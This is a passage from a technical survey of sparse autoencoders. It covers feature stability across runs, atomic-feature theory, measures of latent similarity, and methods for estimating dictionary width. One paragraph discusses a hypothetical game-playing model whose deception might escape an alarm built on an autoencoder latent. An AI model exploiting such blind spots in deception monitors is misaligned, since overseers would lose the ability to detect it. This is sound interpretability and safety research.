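Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, separate runs learn the same latents, provided that training finds the best possible dictionary and that the loss has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. Whether there is only one is the point in dispute, so more data alone cannot settle it.

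Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which latents fail to recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated for each latent how often a similar decoder direction appeared in the other runs. The average was about 75 per cent, but few latents were near it. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

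Latents in the unstable group fired less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable latents, even though four times as many were removed to make up for their less frequent firing.

The directions of the unstable latents, however, lay mostly in a smaller region of the activation space, and this region was similar from run to run. In three dimensions, for example, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (2, 2, −1), (−1, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 2), each divided by 3. No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 finds no matches, even though both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues think that runs with different seeds often differ in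 this way. If so, a group of dimensions recurs across runs, as one would expect if some features are manifolds, and no unique list of single directions describes it.

### The atomic theory

Song and colleagues cite an older theorem that gives conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. If two dictionaries of the same size both reproduce a sufficiently varied set of vectors exactly, using at most k latents per vector, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their directions. For n latents, the theorem relies on a set of k × C(n, k)² vectors, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. For 16,384 latents with 32 active, that is about 10²⁰⁰ vectors. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this, and it does not compare dictionaries of different sizes.

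Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further. They assume that a model represents every input x by a vector of the form

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here a₁ to a_M are fixed directions and z₁(x) to z_M(x) are the strengths of M atomic features on that input. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable from the vector. In symbols, if A is the matrix with these directions as columns, there is a constant γ > 0 such that

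‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of numbers v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet this condition for K = 1 but fail it for K = 2, because equal amounts of all three cancel to zero.

Suppose, finally, that every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Their uniqueness theorem then compares the atomic dictionary with any other dictionary that meets the same condition and reproduces every vector exactly:

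- It can't manage with fewer than K active latents on every input.
- If it has fewer than M latents, it must use at least 2K of them on some input.
- If it has M latents and never uses more than K, it is the atomic dictionary with its latents in a different order.

A further theorem shows that, for almost any choice of directions, a smaller dictionary needs many more active latents. If the dictionary is cut from M latents to M′, at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M of them must be active on some input, where d is the number of entries in each vector. When d is 3,072, a dictionary 10 per cent too small would need more than 300 active latents on some input. If the assumptions hold, the required size is a definite number, but only for dictionaries that keep few latents active.

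The theorem doesn't apply to the blue-square dictionary, because nothing in the example is both red and blue, and every colour has the same strength whenever it appears. The nine combination latents can therefore represent each input with one active latent, while the six atomic latents need two, without contradicting the theorem. If blue could instead have strength 2 while square had strength 1, along perpendicular directions, a single latent pointing equally along both could at best produce 1.5 of each. That would leave a squared error of 0.5 out of a total squared magnitude of 5, while separate latents for blue and square would leave no error.

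Peng and colleagues provide machine-checked proofs, so the doubt is about their assumptions. Real concepts often exclude one another, as the days of the week do, and many form hierarchies in which a child concept never appears without its parent. The assumption that the sum is exact is also strong, because earlier work could not attribute a large part of the reconstruction error to missing directions.

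### What a dictionary that is too small should find

Nobody can train a dictionary of the right size without knowing M. The recovery principle, the second main result of Peng and colleagues, therefore concerns a dictionary with only m latents, where m is less than M. It says that the dictionary will contain a close match for atomic feature i if

frequency of feature i ≥ C × (combined frequency of all features after the m commonest)

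where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As m grows, the right-hand side shrinks, and the dictionary recovers a longer and longer run of the commonest features.

The reasoning resembles choosing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then also need a word such as "nosidewalk" to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" cover the same situations with less effort, so even a small vocabulary tends to include them.

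The guarantee covers few features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary has to be four times as large to guarantee twice as many. If frequencies fall as 1/i, as in Zipf's law, the inequality guarantees almost no features unless m is close to M. The theorem also assumes that exactly K features are active on every input, that the autoencoder uses the same K, and that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees, and they still worked with some error in K.

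A related theorem covers families of one parent feature and two child features. It predicts that a large enough dictionary has latents that fire for the parent and for each child. It does not determine the latents' directions, because part of the parent's direction can move into a child's without changing their sum.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the number active on each text rose from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest.

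One prediction is that the most common features persist as dictionaries grow. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of directions for the Gemini model and 69 per cent for the Nemotron model had a match, with a similarity of at least 0.7, in all five larger dictionaries. More common latents were more likely to persist.

Dictionaries trained on different text should also share the features that are common in both. When dictionaries of 16,384 latents were trained on five collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched between one collection and another. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, usually had no matches, and at most 15 per cent of them matched. This comparison is fairly weak, because a small change in the data can rotate components with similar variances. Some of the collections also overlapped.

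The prediction about parent latents is the most surprising, because feature splitting appears to remove general latents permanently. On average, latents at every level of three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species) matched their labels best in the two largest dictionaries. For the prefix "a", Peng and colleagues tracked the parent latent's recall on four longer prefixes.

| Latents | Active per text | Recall on "ah" | On "ab" | On "ap" | On "as" |
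|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle-sized dictionary, latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of the parent latent's cases in its place. In the largest dictionary, the parent fired on nearly all of its cases again, while the more specific latents remained.

Peng and colleagues describe the intermediate latents as molecules, which mix the directions of several atoms. A small dictionary has one molecule for a parent feature and all its children. A medium one has a molecule for each child that includes some of the parent's direction, and a large one has separate atoms. For example, one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary has separate latents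 for these meanings.

However, the dip in the middle disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest. The parent seems to have been lost because too few latents could fire, so its return is weaker evidence that width alone restores parents.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Leask and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to contain more combinations, while Peng and colleagues expect fewer. Part of the conflict may come from the settings. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the number of latents grew 128-fold while the average number active rose only from 35 to 44. According to the atomic theory, molecules should form under these conditions, so the breakdown of "Einstein" is compatible with the theory. On that reading, "Einstein" is an atom with some of the direction for scientists mixed in.

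Allowing more active latents does not reliably increase the overlap between seeds, though. Paulo and Belrose found that it reduced the overlap on Pythia-160M. The main tests of the atomic theory varied dictionary size and training text, and did not address that result.

The two studies also used different kinds of vector. Leask and colleagues used internal activations of language models, which change from token to token and feed into later computation. Peng and colleagues used embeddings, which summarise a finished text and are trained so that distances between texts are meaningful. They propose testing internal activations next. Until someone runs that test, the atomic theory has no direct support in the setting where most people use sparse autoencoders.

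Persistence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a similarity threshold of 0.7 is low. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, a latent that combines them equally has a similarity of 0.71 to each. A small dictionary's "blue" latent would therefore count as persisting in a larger dictionary that contained only combinations. Comparing when latents fire is a stricter test. With three colours and three shapes, all equally common, the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is only 0.5. More convincingly, 60 per cent of the Gemini latents and 66 per cent of the Nemotron latents still persisted when Peng and colleagues matched them by correlation, again with a threshold of 0.7.

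Even so, these results concern latents from a dictionary of 4,096. Seventy per cent of that is about 2,900 latents, or 2 per cent of the size of the largest dictionary, and they are mostly the common ones. A latent can also recur in every dictionary because it is a mixture that always lowers the loss. Running a meta-autoencoder on the persistent latents would help test whether they are atomic. If Leask and colleagues are right, these latents should break down into interpretable parts, as "Einstein" did.

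The evidence so far is consistent with a stable set of common features and a much larger number of latents that depend on the seed, the sparsity setting and the amount of training. It does not show whether those latents would become stable in a dictionary large enough to contain every feature.

### Features of the model or of the text

Even if every autoencoder found the same features, those features might describe the text more than the model. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by sparse autoencoders* describes a hypothetical language model trained on everything except Wikipedia. An autoencoder trained on that model's activations, using text that includes Wikipedia, learns a latent for Wikipedia's citation format. The latent compresses the activations well, but nothing in the model's training would have led it to reserve a direction for that format.

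The post's other example matters more for safety. Suppose a model plays the board game Risk, and an autoencoder finds a latent that fires on strategic deception. The model may have no such feature and instead use a broader one for power dynamics, which happened to produce deception in similar situations throughout the games. An alarm built on the latent would then miss deception in other settings. The post proposes testing whether someone can tell five real latents from five invented ones by examining the model without the data set. A latent that belongs to the model should be detectable in its weights or in how it responds to changes along the latent's direction.

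The overlap between dictionaries trained on different text gives a partial answer, because a latent that appears in both is less likely to come from the peculiarities of one collection. Shared latents could still reflect patterns common to nearly all text, and 41 to 74 per cent of the latents had no match in the other dictionary.

### What counts as the same feature

All these results depend on how one decides whether two latents are the same. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures for each pair of dictionaries: the average of each latent's highest similarity to any latent in the other dictionary, the share of latents whose highest similarity exceeds 0.7, and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's strict test. All three compare the latents' weights, but there are other ways to compare latents.

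Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three kinds of similarity. Write d₁ and d₂ for the decoder directions of two latents, scaled to length 1, and h₁ and h₂ for their activation values. Similarity of direction is the cosine d₁ · d₂. Similarity of firing is

average(h₁h₂) / √(average(h₁²) × average(h₂²))

which is 1 if the activations always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if the latents never fire together. For similarity of effect, a researcher removes each latent's contribution in turn and compares the resulting changes in the model's output.

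Matching latents by direction and matching them by when they fire can give opposite results, even when both autoencoders reconstruct every vector exactly. Suppose one dictionary has a single latent for base64 text, and another has four latents with the same direction, each firing on a different quarter of the cases. Each of the four has a direction similarity of 1 with the single latent but a firing similarity of √0.25, or 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, all four match by direction and none matches by firing.

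If the rest of the network were linear, the effect similarity of two latents would equal their firing similarity multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the network has transformed them. Two latents with the same direction would then have an effect similarity of zero if they never fired together. Latents with perpendicular directions could have identical effects if they always fired together and later layers mapped both directions to the same output. Real networks are only approximately linear, and only over small changes, so researchers have to measure effects directly.

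Suvorikova and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no match with fractions. They weight each latent by its average squared activation, then redistribute one dictionary's weights over the other's so that, overall, weight moves between latents that are as similar as possible. In two dictionaries for a tiny model of children's stories, one latent from each fired mainly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second's weight, and the rest came from other latents. The first latent is therefore almost contained in the second, which a single similarity score would not show.

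The fractions depend on the comparison text and the similarity measure, so this method doesn't produce a count of distinct features either. A similarity threshold does produce a count, but the count can depend on the order in which latents are compared. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs and discarded any with a similarity of at least 0.7 to one they had already kept. Given latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", that rule keeps two if "blue" comes first and only one if "blue square" comes first.

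## Ways to estimate the required dictionary size

Researchers can try to estimate the required dictionary size indirectly, from how well dictionaries agree, how activation is shared among latents, how much a layer could store, or how rare a concept they want to cover. They cannot find it by counting latents, because the count depends on the dictionary they train and on how they match latents. Some of the indirect methods estimate something other than the required size.

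### Agreement between dictionaries

One of the earliest methods comes from Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which the AI safety company published in 2022. It compares dictionaries of different sizes using mean max cosine similarity. For each decoder direction in the smaller dictionary, the researcher finds the most similar direction in the larger one, and then averages these highest similarities:

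MMCS = average over i of (largest aᵢ · bⱼ over all j)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are directions of length 1 from the smaller and the larger dictionary. Suppose the smaller dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the larger has (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The highest similarities are 1 and 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.9.

The researcher trains dictionaries of many sizes, compares each with all the larger ones, and chooses the size at which agreement peaks. The method assumes that there is only one correct set of features, so two dictionaries of the right size should both learn it and agree. A dictionary that is too small has to mix features, which lowers its agreement with larger ones. Two dictionaries that are both too large contain spare latents that need not match.

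Conjecture's researchers tried this on artificial vectors with 256 dimensions, built from 512 features of which about five were present at a time. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features recovered almost all the features. The researchers reported that agreement between dictionaries, which they could measure without knowing the features, also peaked where they expected. But agreement was high over a range of sizes that included some below 512, and appears to have been highest at 256. A small dictionary may learn only the most common features. Each of its latents would then have a close match in every larger dictionary, even though half the features are missing from the small one.

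On a language model with 31 million parameters, the method gave no clear answer. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions, and the researchers could not tell whether the faint region of higher agreement ended within the sizes they had trained. They also found no dead latents, even in their largest dictionaries. In the artificial data, dead latents had appeared only when the dictionary was too large or the sparsity penalty too strong. Taken at face value, the absence of dead latents meant that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, or about 400 per dimension. One of the researchers later regretted publishing the figure because many readers took it too seriously, and strongly suspected that the dictionaries had not trained for long enough.

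In large dictionaries too, dead latents were a poor sign that no more latents were needed. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had over 21 million dead latents but still lacked latents for about 40 per cent of the London boroughs. Those latents had died during training even though there was more to learn.

Agreement between training runs has a similar weakness. Paulo and Belrose found that separate runs share fewer latents as dictionaries grow, so agreement may peak at a small size for reasons unrelated to the number of features. Researchers also have to train dictionaries larger than the right size to see agreement peak and then fall, which they cannot do if the right size is in the billions. Comparing runs is more useful for identifying stable latents, as Peng and colleagues did.

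### The effective number of features

The method of Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, needs only one trained dictionary. They add up each latent's activation over a sample of inputs and divide it by the total for all latents. This gives latent i a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

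H is the entropy of the shares. If four latents have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. Dead latents do not increase F. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons a network would need to carry the same features without interference.

They tested the measure, F, on 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into five neurons. F computed from trained dictionaries had a correlation of 0.94 with F computed from the networks' own weights. F therefore ranks these networks roughly correctly, although a correlation doesn't show that F equals the number of features.

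Bereska and colleagues tested whether F keeps rising as the dictionary grows. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks of four bits each, which limits how many meaningful features the networks could have, and varied the dictionary size from 32 to 1,024 latents. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01, it was still rising at the largest size, which they attribute to feature splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

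On this task the researchers knew the count had a limit, so a count that kept rising had to be wrong. They would not know of such a limit in a language model, so a rising count could mean that the penalty was too weak or that the dictionary was still too small.

The best evidence that F can be an actual count comes from small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence. Bereska and colleagues measured about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. When they forced the networks into fewer dimensions, performance began to drop once there were about as many dimensions as effective features. But the features in these tasks are probably not sparse, in which case interference between them would be too damaging for the networks to use superposition. The test therefore does not show that F is an actual count in a network that does use superposition.

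In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active, and the main text gives an F of 5,600 (a figure caption gives 10,000). A dictionary of 5,600 latents would probably be too small for that layer, because F gives very little weight to rare latents, and capturing rare features is the main reason to build a large dictionary. If the shares follow Zipf's law, so that the nth largest share is 1/n of the largest, F is about 11,000 for a million features and only about 40,000 for 10 million.

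Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count. Such comparisons become harder as networks grow, because a dictionary of fixed size probably covers a smaller share of a larger network's features. They also tried to keep feature splitting from inflating F by identifying groups of latents that always fire together. Their first attempt used the eigenvalues of a co-occurrence matrix, but it could not detect superposition because it could never find more independent groups than the layer has neurons.

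### The shortest description

A dictionary can also compress activation vectors, and the best width might be the one that compresses them most. Bereska and colleagues credit this idea to Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), who showed that the best autoencoder by this standard balances accurate reconstruction with a simple description.

To send one vector, the sender must state which latents are active, how strongly each is active, and what correction the reconstruction needs. A full count also includes the bits needed to send the dictionary once. The researcher adds up the bits for each candidate width and chooses the width with the smallest total. This total includes a penalty for every extra latent, which the ordinary training loss does not, so it discourages splits that gain little.

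In the example of three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape has two of its six latents active on any input. Identifying which of the 15 possible pairs is active takes log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits. With one latent for each combination, one of nine is active, which takes log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits. The larger dictionary saves 0.7 bits per input but has three extra directions. If each direction consists of 768 numbers of 8 bits, the extra directions take 18,432 bits, and the larger dictionary becomes the better choice after about 25,000 inputs. But a better code could use the fact that every input has exactly one colour and one shape. Six latents would then also need only 3.2 bits per input, and the smaller dictionary would be the better choice for any number of inputs.

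The result therefore depends on the amount of data, the code, and how accurately the receiver must recover each vector. Under the formula Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, widening a dictionary from 1 million to 17 million latents, with 32 active, lowers the remaining error from 0.36 to 0.30 of the variance. Naming each active latent then takes 4 more bits, or 128 in all. If the receiver needs an accurate correction, halving the error saves half a bit for each dimension the error occupies. This smaller reduction would save about 500 bits if the error were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, so the wider dictionary would be better. If the error occupied only 256 dimensions, the saving would be about 30 bits, and the narrower dictionary would be better.

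For a large network, researchers have to decide which part of the remaining reconstruction error is worth describing. How accurate the reconstruction must be to preserve the network's computation is a more relevant standard than a perfect copy of the vector, because later layers may not use much of the vector. Researchers have to measure the required accuracy separately for each layer.

### How many features a layer could hold

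Instead of training dictionaries, a researcher can ask how many features would fit into the layer. Shi and colleagues review a result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few measurements. Let M be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of dimensions. With suitable feature directions, a sparse-optimisation method can recover every combination of k active features exactly if

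d ≥ C k ln(M / k)

for some constant C. Solving for M gives

M ≤ k × exp(d / (Ck))

Suppose the layer has 4,096 dimensions and 64 active features, so that d / k is also 64.

| Constant C | exp(d / (Ck)) | Multiplied by k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| 2 | 8 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 9 million | 570 million |
| 8 | 3,000 | 190,000 |

The general result doesn't specify the constant C, and changing it from 4 to 1 multiplies the estimate by about 10²¹. The number of active features, k, matters just as much, because k and C are multiplied together in the exponent. Doubling d raises the table's estimate of 9 million to 8 × 10¹³ if k stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if k also doubles.

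Even with a known constant, M would not be the required dictionary size. The condition is sufficient for recovery, so the layer could hold M features and possibly more, but M doesn't measure how many a trained network uses. The guarantee also requires directions with special properties, which random directions can have but trained ones may not.

It also assumes a stronger method of reading features than a standard autoencoder's encoder. Shi and colleagues compare this method with a single linear map that must read every feature to within an error ε. The number of dimensions sufficient for such a map grows with k² ln M / ε². In our example k² is 4,096, so the exponent falls from 64 / C to ε² / C. Unless C is very small, this exponent is less than 1 and the guarantee covers hardly any features. A ReLU encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear step, and its performance depends on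 which features occur together and how strongly. The survey gives no general formula for ReLU encoders.

A different limit applies to features that a network must compute from other features. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that must be able to output any chosen list of pairwise combinations, such as "feature 3 and feature 8 are both present". If the number of layers and the numerical precision are fixed, the length of the list can grow no faster than d² / log d. For 4,096 dimensions this is about 2 million, multiplied by another unknown constant, and doubling the dimensions raises the 2 million to about 7.4 million. This limit grows more slowly than the exponential one, but it applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list. A single trained network computes only one set of functions, which may need fewer resources.

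### The rarest concept worth finding

The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet is more practical because it starts from what the researcher wants to find. Under this rule, a concept has a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency is about one divided by the number of alive latents.

To use the rule, a researcher lists the concepts that matter and estimates how often each occurs in the training text. If the rarest occurs once in 5 million tokens, the dictionary needs about 5 million alive latents. If the researcher expects 36 per cent of latents to be alive after training, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, the width should be about 14 million. About half of all concepts that rare would still be missing, so reliable coverage requires a larger dictionary.

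The rule applies to a particular collection of text, and the same concept can be much more common in specialised text. It also doesn't predict how well a latent covers its concept, and splitting and absorption may reduce that coverage. If concepts on curved manifolds take up many latents, the frequency the rule predicts for a larger dictionary may be too optimistic.

The rule sets no upper limit on dictionary size, because there are always rarer concepts to list. The language model's training might set one, because a model cannot have learned a concept that hardly ever appeared in its training data. In a hypothetical case where a model trained on 15 trillion tokens and needed 1,000 examples to learn a concept, the rarest concept it learned would occur once in 15 billion tokens. A dictionary would then need about 15 billion alive latents to have an even chance of including that concept. It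 would need about 150 billion if the model could learn a concept from only 100 examples, and 1.5 billion if the model needed 10,000. A model that trained on more text, or learned from fewer examples, would need a larger dictionary, even if its activation vectors had no more dimensions.

All three figures fall within OpenAI's range of billions or trillions of features. This supports the range only weakly, because the calculation extrapolates a rule from dictionary widths of 1 million to 34 million and assumes that every learned concept gets one latent.

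### Testing an estimator on planted features

Researchers can test an estimator on synthetic data, where they choose the number of features themselves. For instance, they can generate vectors from 10,000 planted features and check whether the estimator returns 10,000. SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), is a public benchmark with known features. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* to test whether their training method recovers planted features, including rare ones.

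An estimator that fails on artificial data is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that works on artificial data may still fail on a language model, as Conjecture's did. Its researchers suggested several possible reasons. Language models might have more features per dimension than the two in the artificial data, their features might vary in direction instead of each having exactly one, and their rare features might be much rarer. The artificial data also had no background noise.

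One proposal is to adjust the artificial data until dictionaries trained on it behave like those trained on the language model. The number of features planted in the data could then serve as an estimate of the number in the real layer. For example, if data with 100,000 planted features reproduced the language model's curves for error, dead latents and agreement, and data with 10,000 did not, a researcher might infer that the real layer has closer to 100,000 features.

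The inference would be weak if other explanations could produce the same curves. Adding noise or adding features can prevent dictionaries from agreeing. Michaud and colleagues showed that error can fall as a power law both when each new latent finds a new feature and when most new latents go to a single manifold. Matching several measurements at once would rule out some combinations, but the estimate would still depend on what kinds of feature the researcher put into the artificial data.

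### Width and L0 together

Every method that uses a trained dictionary also depends on the number of active latents. For example, two features, a and b, might have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. Each occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs, and they occur together on the other 20 per cent, so each input contains 1.2 features on average.

| Latents | Average number active | Result |
|---|---|---|
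| 2 | 1 | One latent matches its feature, the other tilts 22.5 degrees away from its own, and some error remains |
| 2 | 1.2 | The latents match a and b, with no error |
| 2 | 2 | No error, but many other pairs of directions also give none |
| 3 | 1 | Latents for a, b and their combination, with no error |

Suppose the data contain two features, a and b, and the researcher allows only one latent to be active per input. Two latents that match a and b cannot reconstruct the inputs on which both features occur. Training lowers the average error by tilting one of the latents towards the other feature, even though two is the right number of latents. A third latent removes the error, so a researcher who widens the dictionary until the error stops falling will conclude that it needs three.

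Setting the number of active latents too high can let wrong directions reconstruct every input as well as the true features do. With two latents active on every input, for instance, the directions (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) do this. Only the row with an average of 1.2 has both the right number of active latents and the right directions, but the bottom row also has no error, so we can't tell which is correct from reconstruction alone.

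Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 implies that allowing more active latents can lower the error as much as using a far wider dictionary. Estimating the dictionary size needed for a given error therefore requires first fixing L0, the number of active latents.

In their first experiments, Conjecture's researchers found that larger dictionaries needed a higher sparsity coefficient, so they had to search over dictionary size and coefficient together. Part of this effect probably came from their loss function, which divided the sparsity penalty by the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each activation. One of the researchers later called this division a mistake that had made good settings harder to find.

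It would help to estimate the number of active features separately. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, proposed several measures, one of which is

active features ≈ average sum of activations / average largest activation

If the activations on every input are 4, 2, 1 and 1, their sum divided by the largest is 8 / 4, or 2. This measure is more stable than counting every nonzero value because weak activations count for less than strong ones.

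On synthetic data, this measure and a related one based on the training loss were accurate up to about 20 active features and then levelled off. Deng and colleagues found that varying the dictionary size changed the results little, but accuracy could fall when features far outnumbered dimensions. In small language models, they found that the number of active features grew with the dimension of the token embeddings, but more slowly. Many dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B have an L0 of 100 or more, well above the range in which the measure worked. The measure could therefore miss an increase in active features in a large model, and a researcher who relied on it might set L0 too low and then compensate with unnecessary latents.

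### How researchers choose in practice

Researchers usually train dictionaries at a few expansion factors, such as 8, 16 and 32, and compare their reconstruction error, dead latents and results on a task. They may repeat this at several values of L0. This identifies the best of the dictionaries they trained, which is often enough for a particular application.

In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) chose 32 active latents and an expansion factor of 16 for networks that outline tumours and other structures in brain scans. Smaller factors gave broader latents that were harder to interpret, and larger ones encouraged splitting. They then compared dictionaries trained on different groups of patients. The dictionaries for adult and child brain tumours shared 58.9 per cent of their latents. Overlap between dictionaries can depend on width, so another expansion factor might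 have given a different percentage. Researchers should check conclusions based on shared latents at more than one width.

The mix of training data can also affect the choice of dictionary size. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on networks that control robots. One dictionary had to represent image patches, words and planned actions, but most of the training vectors came from image patches. They made it several times wider than the activation vector so that some latents would be left for words and actions. For one of the networks, an alarm based on the named latents detected failing attempts about as well as one based on the full activation vector (AUC 0.991 versus 0.988). The latents therefore contained enough information for that alarm, but they may not have covered everything the network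 represents.

Dictionaries for different networks can have the same expansion factor without being comparable. With 4,096 dimensions, a factor of 16 gives 65,536 latents. If all of them were alive and the frequency rule applied, a concept would have to occur about once in 65,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent. Reaching concepts that occur once in a billion tokens would take an expansion factor of at least 244,000. Keeping the factor at 16 for a network with twice as many dimensions doubles the number of latents, but the number of features may not double.

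Researchers may stop widening a dictionary when its task results stop improving, but results can level off long before the dictionary has found every feature. Vafaii and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000 to 524,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They measured how well single latents detected concepts, and whether an edit could change one attribute without disturbing others. Results for the existing methods largely levelled off as the dictionaries grew, while their own method, BeFOND, kept improving. A researcher who tested only the existing methods could have concluded from the plateau that the layer had no more features to find.

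BeFOND replaces the encoder of a standard autoencoder with repeated adjustments to the activations for each input, so that a latent that explains part of the vector reduces the activity of others with overlapping directions. It also scales each latent's updates according to how often the latent is expected to fire. This corrects for the slow learning of rare features in ordinary training, where a latent that fires on one token in a million gets far fewer useful updates than one that fires on one in a thousand.

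At the largest width, it matched a public autoencoder at detecting concepts after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the public one. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would probably not appear in that sample, so the result does not show that 6 million tokens are enough to find every feature. The comparison also covers only one layer of one model, and random baselines do surprisingly well on concept-detection tests. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the best width depends on the training method as well as the network.

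Of the six methods, the frequency rule is probably the most useful for planning a dictionary, because a researcher can set a target and calculate the dictionary size needed before training. The others are better suited to comparing networks, choosing between trained dictionaries or testing an estimator. The table compares the methods with an ordinary sweep.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Where it breaks down in larger networks |
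|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between dictionaries | Dictionaries below and above the right size | The size at which directions agree best | Separate runs agree less as width grows, and the largest dictionaries may be unaffordable |
| Effective number of features | Activations of one dictionary | A count weighted towards common, strong latents | Rare features hardly affect it, and weak sparsity inflates it |
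| Shortest description | Several dictionaries, a code and a required accuracy | The width with the fewest total bits | Nobody has a standard rule for the accuracy that later layers need |
| Geometric limits | Dimensions and number of active features | A number of features that could fit | Unknown constants change the answer by many orders of magnitude |
| Concept frequency | The rarest concept of interest and the share of latents that survive | The width for an even chance of a latent | It has no natural stopping point, and rare concepts need billions of latents |
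| Synthetic data | A chosen set of planted features | A test of the other methods | The planted features may not resemble the real ones |
| Sweep over expansion factors | Several widths and values of L0, and a task | The best dictionary among those trained | A plateau may reflect the training method or the task |
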